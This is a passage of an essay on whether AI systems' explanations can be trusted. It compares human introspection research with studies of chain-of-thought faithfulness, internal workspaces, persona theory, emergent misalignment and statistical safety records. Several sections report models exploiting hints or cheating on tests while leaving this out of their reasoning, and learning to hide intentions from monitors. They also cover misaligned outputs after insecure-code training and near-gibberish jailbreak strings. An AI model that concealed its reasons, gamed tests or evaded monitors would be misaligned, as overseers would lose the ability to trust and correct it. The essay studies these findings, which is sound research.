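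People can also report accurately how they make some less rule-bound choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed in nine respects, such as size or the quality of the plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each one. The correlation between these reports and the weights calculated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and earned money for accuracy, described that person's method less accurately than the person did. This contradicts the finding about the job applicant, and suggests that people know something about their decisions that they don't learn from watching their own behavior.

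Two things limit what these figures show. About half of the participants in the studies of homes used only one of the nine features, which is easy to report, although the correlations without those participants were still 0.75 and 0.82. The participants could also see every feature that was supposed to matter, and nobody had arranged for something like the position of the stockings to influence them.

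So the owner can trust his accountant's explanations more on some questions than on others. She can probably say correctly why the invoice belongs in March, because she applied a rule. If he asks why she thinks a new supplier is honest, her answer may leave out what actually persuaded her, such as the supplier's accent.

### Testing a model with a planted hint

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. An explanation can be plausible, or even correctly justify the answer, without being faithful. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call the *chain of thought*. Researchers have to test whether this text is faithful, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

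1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, though researchers have to allow for answers that would have changed by chance.
4. They check whether the chain of thought admits that the hint played a part.

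This resembles the stocking study, with a model in place of the shopper. A 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues resembled it even more closely. They gave models several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on a new question, but the reasons they wrote almost never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, mentioned hints that changed their answers. Across six kinds of hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and R1's did so 39% of the time. One hint stated that the model had gained unauthorized access to the right answer, which a supervisor would want to know. Claude mentioned that hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were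 longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space.

Chen and colleagues also trained Claude on harder problems, where useful reasoning should help it get the right answer. Its chains of thought became more faithful at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they trained models in situations where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time. In most of these situations, their chains of thought mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time, and sometimes gave a made-up justification for the wrong answer instead.

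We can't tell from these percentages whether models or people are more honest about their reasons. Most of the hints were given to the model in plain words, so mentioning one a quarter of the time is not clearly better than the shoppers' failure to name the position of the stockings. A closer human equivalent would be a shopper who heard an expert recommend the right-hand pair, chose it, and then talked only about the fabric. The models Chen and colleagues tested are also old by now, so we can't infer from their rates how often a current model would mention a hint. The experiments do show that a chain of thought can omit something that changed the answer, and that training can make a model exploit a hint without making it mention the hint.

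In 2025, another group at Anthropic traced a model's internal computation and found that it did not match the model's explanation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method that children learn in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

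Nisbett and Wilson's account of people fits this case well. The model had learned from human writing how people explain sums, and it gave a plausible explanation of that kind. But Morris and colleagues cite the steps of mental arithmetic as something people *can* consciously report, so the model failed at a kind of self-report that people do well. Its explanation would still help a child learn addition, but it would be much less useful to an engineer who wanted to predict which sums the model would get wrong.

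### Whether a model can detect its own internal states

In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published experiments that tested models' introspection more directly. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice a thought when Lindsey had added nothing. In successful cases the model reported something unusual before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words.

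In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said it was a mistake. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. This closely parallels the card trick with the photographs, except that the model seems to have compared the word with some trace of what it had been about to say, which Lindsey falsified by adding the pattern. Most of Johansson's participants failed to make such a comparison with the faces.

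*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, a December 2025 paper by other researchers, reproduced the 20% success rate with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. However, performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the wording or asked the model to pick the concept from a list. The model was better at judging how strong the added pattern was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

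Models may therefore have some access to their internal states, but it is narrow and unreliable. Noticing an internal state is also different from knowing why one acted. A man may notice that he is angry without realizing that hunger caused his anger, and a model that detects a concept in its activity may still be unable to say whether that concept changed its answer.

### Reading the chain of thought as a safeguard

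A chain of thought can be useful even if it isn't a complete explanation. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to solve a long problem. Those steps are then part of how it produces the answer, so a supervisor who reads them sees some of the actual work. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this need for written steps makes seriously harmful plans harder to hide, since such plans usually take many steps. In their experiments, models could learn to hide their intentions from a monitor, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

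The planted hints mostly tested cases where a model didn't need to write out its reasoning. It can follow a professor's suggestion, for example, without mentioning it. People are similarly better at reporting the steps of a calculation than a passing influence on a judgement.

Reading a model's chain of thought can be useful for catching cheating, but developers can easily make it less so. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read its chain of thought caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions, because the first model often wrote down what it intended. When the researchers penalized it in training for writing such intentions, it mostly stopped writing about the cheating but continued to cheat.

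In September 2026 OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore has to recheck, for each new model, how much the reasoning reveals. This also weakens Altman's comparison. People may explain themselves poorly, but they do so in much the same way from one generation to the next, and we have had time to learn which of their explanations to doubt.

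### Keeping to a reason once it is given

Chater and Myers, in their article for Warwick Business School, suggest that introspection by people and by AI may not be so different. Suppose this is right, and the accountant and the bookkeeping program are equally likely to be wrong about why they entered an invoice under March. Peters argues that the accountant's explanation could still be worth more than the program's.

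His argument begins with the claim that giving a reason both describes a past event and makes a commitment. If a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, she commits herself to treating lack of experience as a reason in future. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will criticize her for being inconsistent rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. People learn from childhood to expect such criticism and to act in line with what they have said. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*, because people use statements about their minds to shape those minds.

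The recruiter's explanation, that the applicant lacked experience, may have been false when she gave it. Perhaps she disliked the applicant's manner. But she now has to act consistently with what she said, so lack of experience has some influence on her next decision. Her explanation can therefore become a better guide to her later decisions than it was to the first.

Peters finds some support in follow-ups to the photograph experiment. When participants chose between the same faces again, those who had received the wrong photograph tended to choose the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally picked. In a similar experiment about politics, people received false feedback about which side of an issue they had supported, and many defended the opposite view without noticing. Their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

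He contrasts this with a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Suppose it relies on ethnicity, but a second program that explains its predictions says it relies on age, because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will predict many of the results correctly, but it will fail for prisoners who don't fit that correlation. The second program has no influence on the first, so the mistake will continue until a programmer finds it. By contrast, a parole officer who cited age would come under pressure to base decisions on it.

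Peters adds that good reasons may have shaped an expert's intuitions even if she can't explain them. A doctor in training learns explicit rules and reasons, and applies them slowly at first. After years of practice, she recognizes an illness at a glance. She may have forgotten the reasons, but they helped form the habit. The program, by contrast, found its own correlations in data. Peters acknowledges that people also absorb prejudices in this way, so the argument works only where the training was sound.

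He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for these reasons, and accepts that people often fail to do what they say. When he wrote, he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. Because others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, he infers that people mostly keep to their stated reasons. That is weak evidence, because few of us see enough of another person's decisions to notice inconsistency. A recruiter who rejects black applicants for lack of experience and overlooks the same lack in white ones may never face an accusation. The follow-up experiments show that giving reasons can make people more predictable, but what they became predictable about was a preference that an experimenter had given them.

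Peters was writing about systems in which one program decides and another explains. In a chatbot, the same network does both, so his argument needs testing again. Something like mindshaping could happen within a single conversation, because everything the model has written becomes part of its input. If a bookkeeping program has written that the delivery date determines the month, that sentence can influence how it treats the next invoice. But the program loses nothing by abandoning the rule, and it may give up a correct answer when a user objects.

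The sentence normally stops influencing the program when the conversation ends. It carries over to the next one only if the program has saved it to a memory or the owner has added it to the standing instructions. Adding it might work well, but the owner then has to make sure that the rule is written down and that the program follows it. Other customers' copies of the same program may give different reasons for identical entries, and no copy is accountable for the others.

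Training could have a more lasting effect. Developers can write down how they want a model to behave and train it to behave that way, so that its general statements about itself become more accurate. They could also train it on pairs of explanations and later decisions, rewarding it when they agree. This would be the closest equivalent to the upbringing that Peters describes. However, it would measure agreement only in the cases that someone checks. Chen and colleagues' models learned to earn their reward while leaving out how they did it, and a model might similarly learn to give explanations that are easy to satisfy, such as "I considered all the relevant information", which is consistent with almost any entry in the books.

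Defenders of the argument from human opacity can fairly say that people and models both misreport what influenced them, but that doesn't make their explanations equally valuable. If the accountant says that she records invoices under the month of delivery, the owner can expect her to put an April delivery under April and can complain if she doesn't. That is true even if she entered the first invoice out of habit. If the bookkeeping program gives the same explanation, he has a hypothesis about how it works, which he can test on a fresh copy. Until he does, he has little reason to expect the program to treat next month's invoices that way.

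## Whether language models resemble people closely enough

If the bookkeeping program worked much as the accountant does, the owner could predict what it would do by imagining what he would do in its place, as simulation theory describes. Hill thinks AI systems are too different from us for that. How different they are is partly a question of fact, but whether they are too different may depend on what the owner wants to predict. The program might be enough like him that he could predict how it will word a reminder to a late payer, but not which sums it will get wrong.

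### Human writing and brain recordings

Language models learn mostly from what people have written. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this forces the models to learn a good deal about people. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to track what each character wants and knows.

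But writing records what people said and did, not the process in their heads that led to it. Training adjusts a model to predict the words correctly, regardless of how it does so.

Neuroscientists have compared how brains and language models process language by recording people's brains while they listen to a story and running the same story through a model. They fit a formula that predicts the brain's response at each moment from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, then test it on a part of the story they had set aside. The formula usually does much better than chance. However, the researchers choose the weights that make the match as close as possible, and a brain and a model may match because both carry some very simple information. Earlier studies had found that even untrained networks predict brain responses surprisingly well. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed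 widely used recordings and found that each sentence's length and position in the passage could explain this.

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding* cites a correlation of 0.79 between brains and models. The figure appears to come from a 2022 study by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, in which people listened to a radio story and guessed each next word. The researchers compared how often people guessed each word correctly with the probability that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave to the same word. The correlation means that the words people found easy to guess tended to be those GPT-2 rated as likely. The study also recorded brain activity and found parallels there, but the 0.79 figure does not measure them.

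Squaring 0.79 gives 0.62, so GPT-2's probabilities account for about 62% of the variation in how easily people guessed the words. That is impressive for such a small model, but it doesn't show that the model works like a person. A tide table matches the sea far more closely without working like the sea. The agreement was also measured on ordinary words in an ordinary story, so the owner can't tell from it what his program would do if the bank credited the firm with a million pounds by mistake.

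### A structure like the brain's global workspace

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model resembles people in how it organizes information. They drew on *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialized systems that run automatically and separately. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the other systems can use it. For example, you keep your balance without knowing how, but you can talk about what you plan to cook, keep it in mind while you look for your keys, and use it to work out what to buy.

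Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how a slight change in the model's activity at a given layer would alter its chance of producing that word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. The result was a pattern of activity for each word that tends to make the model produce that word, whatever the context. They could then check which patterns were present while the model worked, and swap one for another.

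Researchers asked a language model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the pattern for that word was present. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Such patterns make up only 6–7% of the model's representation of a typical concept, but swapping them brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation did so in only 5%.

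Gurnee and colleagues picked these patterns only because the model could report them, but the patterns also carried its unspoken reasoning. When they replaced the pattern for "ant" with the one for "spider" in a question about an animal's legs, the model's answer changed from 6 to 8. In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its activity, but it wrote only the sentence.

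The model did not need these patterns for routine work. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Similarly, many practised typists can type without looking at the keyboard but can't say where the letters are. When the researchers suppressed the strongest patterns, the model could still classify reviews as favourable or hostile, but its accuracy on questions that needed several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero.

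Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), calls the finding a landmark but urges caution about comparing Claude with a human mind. Claude has no body, and its conversations leave no lasting memory. In the brain, loops of activity can sustain a thought, whereas in Claude information passes through the layers only once for each word or part of a word. Claude can also look back at anything earlier in the conversation, while the contents of the human workspace begin to fade within seconds.

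In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for both reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream whose current contents shape what enters next. A workspace in the full sense of global workspace theory would also need separate specialized systems that all receive its contents, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found those.

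Whatever the structure should be called, it makes some of the model's faults look more like human ones. Like people, the model has some information it can report and a great deal it can't, which may be why its account of how it added 36 and 59 was false. But having a workspace doesn't determine a person's or a model's goals, since honest accountants and embezzlers both have one.

Gurnee and colleagues also found the structure in the base model, the network before it is trained to be an assistant. There it didn't seem to reflect any point of view. For example, when a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller and then said the pain was gone, the base model's patterns at that point were about pain. The finished assistant's patterns included "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user had finished the message. If later training gives the network its point of view, the owner needs to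 know what kind of character that training produces.

### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer a reason to think about an AI assistant as if it were a person, even if the network that runs it is nothing like one. *Pre-training* on huge amounts of text teaches a network to imitate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional people and the robots of science fiction. *Post-training* then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, by making the replies that developers want more likely. According to this *persona selection model*, users deal mainly with that character. They should be able to predict what it will do from its traits, beliefs and aims, just as readers can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do although he exists only in text.

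Some of the evidence comes from odd things assistants say about themselves. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to train an assistant to say such things, but a network that bases its Assistant on human characters might well produce them.

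Other evidence comes from training. In a 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, as an actor might after reading a description of the part. Researchers have also found a direction in models' internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

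These results don't imply that the character is good. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left the model to fill in the goal. It wrote "making paperclips", a goal that Hill says no human would choose. Claude's training is unlikely to have given it that goal. The network represented the Assistant as an AI and apparently took the goal from stories about AI. So the Assistant may resemble a fictional character rather than a real person.

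Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network might have alien aims of its own and play the Assistant only while that serves them. At the other, it might be a neutral simulator with no more aims than the laws of physics. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between asking a question about dice and requesting help with poisoning a city's water. When the model completed the message, the coin landed on the dice question 88% of the time and the poisoning request 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model mostly gave heads and tails about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected what the model wrote for the user. This counts against the view that the network merely predicts likely text, but it doesn't show whether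 the preferences belong to the character or to the network.

They also describe how an assistant might deceive people without playing a dishonest character. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to answer most questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could play an Alice who lies, or it could play an honest Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial would be true and a user would find both characters honest, but would still get a false impression of what the system knows.

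Another difficulty is how the theory treats evidence against it. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suggest that in such cases the network fails to portray a competent person, as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will get it wrong when writing a character who should know it. That is plausible, but a theory that attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to the network is hard to refute. It also gives the owner little help, because a wrong total in his books does the same harm whether the character or the network caused it.

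The theory may also become less accurate. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could teach networks to pursue goals in ways that depend little on any character. They had not noticed the theory predicting assistants' behavior less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression rather than a measurement.

### What people infer from a right answer

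When the owner hired his accountant, he saw her handle a difficult tax question and assumed that she could add up. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make inferences like this about language models. They told participants whether a question had been answered correctly, then asked whether they expected a correct answer to another question. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks, and found that the inferences followed consistent patterns that a computer could learn to predict. According to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's news office, participants were quite good at predicting whether a person would answer correctly, and much worse at predicting whether a language model would.

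Vafa and colleagues then asked how well different models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than simpler ones. Suppose an owner has 100 tasks and, because mistakes would be serious, gives a program only the 40 that look easiest. A strong program would get 90 of the 100 right, but its ten mistakes are all among those 40, so it gets only 30 of them (75%) right. A weak program would get only 60 of the 100 right, but its mistakes are all among the tasks that look hard, so it gets all 40 right. The weak program is much worse overall but much safer for this owner, because it fails only on tasks that he expects to be hard and doesn't give it.

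Newer models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If a model made almost none, it would hardly matter which tasks it got wrong. Until models are that reliable, the owner needs to know which tasks they will get wrong, and his experience with people may mislead him about that.

Exams rely on the same kind of inference. An examiner can't ask a student everything about depreciation, the accounting method that spreads the cost of a van over the years of its use. A few questions are enough because students misunderstand depreciation in a small number of familiar ways, and the examiner can choose questions that catch each one. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including Vafa and Mullainathan, pointed out that this works for a language model only if it misunderstands things in the same ways people do. A model with a different misunderstanding could answer all the chosen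 questions correctly and then depreciate the van twice. Mancoridis and colleagues go further than Sühr and colleagues' objection to human tests by explaining what must be true for such a test to be valid.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But even when they defined a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it about half as often as they would have by guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained a rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme. A person might fail to find a rhyme, but someone who understood the scheme and could hear the mistake probably wouldn't have offered that word.

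These models are all old, and models that reason at length before answering may well catch such mistakes, so we can't use the percentages to judge current ones. But the point about exams still holds, because even a perfect score would show only that the model can answer the questions on the exam. An examiner would need separate evidence that its misunderstandings are like a student's before concluding that it could handle the rest of the subject.

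*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) attributes these failures to how models are built. It compares a language model to a jury that sits for several days, with new jurors every morning. Each group reads the notes that earlier groups left and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. The jury ends with a single verdict that doesn't show how it was reached. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a model's answer, and the mechanism that produces a definition of a rhyme scheme may have little to do with the one that produces a poem using it. A model can also have a sound mechanism and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms outweighed it.

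One objection is that brains also consist of many mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but reply that in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough for us to treat them as one understanding. People who can explain something can usually also use it and spot mistakes in it. Queloz and Beckmann attribute this to coordination within the brain, support from outside, or both. In language models, these abilities do not yet go together to the same extent.

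The finding about the workspace could count against them if the accessible representations form a single stream, because a structure that many parts of the network use could then coordinate those parts. Butlin and colleagues consider it unsettled whether they do. Even if they do, the Spanish passage shows that a model can do skilled work without using those representations, so what it says about a task might be a poor guide to how well it will perform the task.

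### Insecure code and bad character

An experiment from early 2025 is a good test of whether it helps to think of a model as a person. Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the model about other subjects, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

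Developers often give a model extra training on a narrow task, and normally expect it to change only how the model does that task. "Emergent Misalignment" reports that a model trained to write insecure code also expressed hostility to humanity in some of its answers to unrelated questions. Somebody who thinks of a network as a collection of skills has no reason to expect this. Before publishing, the experimenters asked other AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various possible results, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising.

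According to the persona selection model, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips a security hole into a trusting user's program is unlikely to be a competent, honest helper and quite likely to be malicious. Training on thousands of such replies therefore makes the Assistant more like a malicious character, who would also give dangerous advice about other things.

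This account fits several other results that Marks and colleagues describe. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model does not become broadly malicious, even though the assistant writes the same code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully. In another experiment, training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to output the claim that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. The only obvious connection between the bird names and the number of states is that somebody who uses such names is probably from the past.

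Miles Wang and colleagues also looked inside versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found a feature that had become more active. Turning it up increased the bad behaviour, and turning it down reduced it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the extra training seems to have drawn on a representation of such characters that the network had already learned from text.

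Still, it is easier to explain a result than to predict it. The researchers who were surprised could have asked what sort of person writes insecure code, but they had no particular reason to think the question would help. Marks and colleagues do make testable predictions. They expect that training an assistant to deny having confidential instructions will make it more willing to lie in general, whereas training it to say that it can't discuss them will not. They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to a model's pre-training text and got an assistant that behaved worse. Descriptions of AI systems behaving well had the opposite effect. One would expect both results if assistants come to resemble the AIs described in their training text.

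Interpreting the model as if it were a person also gets some of the result wrong. If the owner learned that his accountant had falsified a client's invoices, he would suspect her of stealing from him too, but not of wanting machines to enslave humanity. People are often dishonest at work and kind at home. The trained model behaved more like a film villain whose every opinion is wicked. Yet it gave wicked answers only a fifth of the time, and it could answer the same question wickedly once and normally the next time. Few people who held such views would hold them so inconsistently.

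The useful comparison here is mostly with how readers judge characters from a few details. An accountant who follows orders to falsify one set of accounts doesn't usually become a different person as a result, so developers who relied on their knowledge of how people change would have underestimated how far a fault in one small part of the training could spread.

### Which predictions the likeness supports

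Thinking of a model as a person has worked best for predicting the sort of thing it will say or do in situations people have often written about. It correctly suggests that a model that deceives users in one way may deceive them in others, and that it matters whether somebody asked for the bad code. It even fits some quirks. Gurnee and colleagues found that telling Claude to ignore a topic while it copied a sentence made the topic more active than if nobody had mentioned it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one.

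The studies by Vafa and Mancoridis and their colleagues found that treating a model like a person works poorly for predicting how well it will do something. The approach also fails for inputs that would mean nothing to a person. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues compare this to changing a character's behavior by getting the story's author drunk. Even someone who knew the character perfectly would not predict the change.

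In some cases, the resemblance is only partial. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between two policies, then wrote the start of its answer so that it appeared to have chosen its less preferred one. The model went on to argue for that choice in 88% of cases, although its internal representation of the word "but" was unusually active. The people whom researchers misled about their own political answers behaved similarly, but many of them seem not to have noticed the switch. The owner could discover this difference only by looking inside the model.

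If the bank mistakenly credits the firm with a million pounds, the owner needs his program both to notice the error and to report it. If its developers trained it to act as an honest bookkeeper, and nothing else in its training suggested a different character, he can reasonably expect it to report an error it recognizes. He has less reason to assume it will recognize the error, even if it has passed every accountancy exam, and imagining himself in its place won't help him find out. He would be wise to check even the sums he would never think of checking if his accountant had done them.

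## What a record of good results can show without understanding

Suppose the owner compares a thousand of his bookkeeping program's entries with the original invoices and finds no mistakes. He still doesn't know how the program works, but he has much better evidence that it does its job. Berjon suggested that algorithms could go through trials as medicines do. Such trials are probably the most promising way to defend the use of opaque systems, because they don't require machines to resemble people, but the defense depends on how much a good record can prove.

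### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on results when it lacks explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder for over half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it steadies their moods. Surgeons have used anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness.

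A doctor's impression that a drug works is weak evidence, because many patients get better without treatment. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or the usual treatment. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should then differ only in their treatment. If far more of the patients on the drug recover, the drug is very likely the cause, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

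Doctors have done great harm by relying on explanations without trials. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the participants, who were at high risk of lung cancer, were more likely to develop cancer and die if they took the supplements. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials before approval fail there, although most had a plausible theory behind them.

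London concludes that preferring a simpler AI system to a more accurate one can lead to patients' deaths. Other philosophers have replied that doctors must interpret a system's output, and may get better results from a less accurate system they can understand. Trials could settle that disagreement too, by comparing how patients fare when their doctors use each kind of system.

London thinks a good record justifies only some uses of a system. He wants regulators to approve an AI system only for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He wants developers to test the system on data from varied settings, look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate, and compare patients' outcomes with those under existing care. He also wants hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards.

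Monitoring after approval matters because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will probably include no cases. If a million people then take the drug, about a hundred will develop liver failure, and regulators who hear of these cases can add a warning or withdraw the drug.

Doctors also monitor individual patients. A dose of lithium only a little above the effective one can be poisonous, so they regularly test the patient's blood. They don't know how lithium steadies moods, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they expect trouble if a patient is dehydrated or has failing kidneys. An anaesthetist knows that anaesthetics can stop a patient's breathing, and stays to watch for it. When a drug's mechanism is unknown, doctors usually don't understand one important step in how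 it works but know a good deal about the rest. So far, nobody has comparable knowledge of a large neural network, so medicines are a weaker precedent for deploying AI than they first appear.

### The statistics of a clean record

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of occasions, and a failure on one occasion doesn't make a failure on another more or less likely. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a run, statisticians usually set an upper limit on *p* by rejecting values that would have given the run less than a 5% chance.

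1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

This figure is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean trials, it is 0.3%. The owner who found no mistakes in 1,000 entries can therefore be fairly confident that the program gets fewer than three in a thousand wrong. But if his firm makes 20,000 entries a year, the program could still get up to 60 of them wrong. He could tolerate 60 misdated invoices, but perhaps not 60 payments to the wrong account.

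Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the rate of reported injuries is no higher than for human drivers.

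Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving alone before selling them. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, defends their conclusion. But he points out that the calculation assumes the car, the roads and the way people use the car all stay the same. That assumption fails if a company updates its software every few weeks or expands to a new city.

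The method also works only for failures that people can tolerate while they count them. If a system might cause a catastrophe, a thousand years without one would be reassuring, but nobody could collect that record before deciding whether to use the system.

### The robotaxi record

Waymo runs taxis without drivers and publishes their safety record. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those police recorded for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. For crashes that cause any injury, it also raises the figure for human drivers, because 32% of injury crashes are thought to go unreported. The comparison counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

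| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

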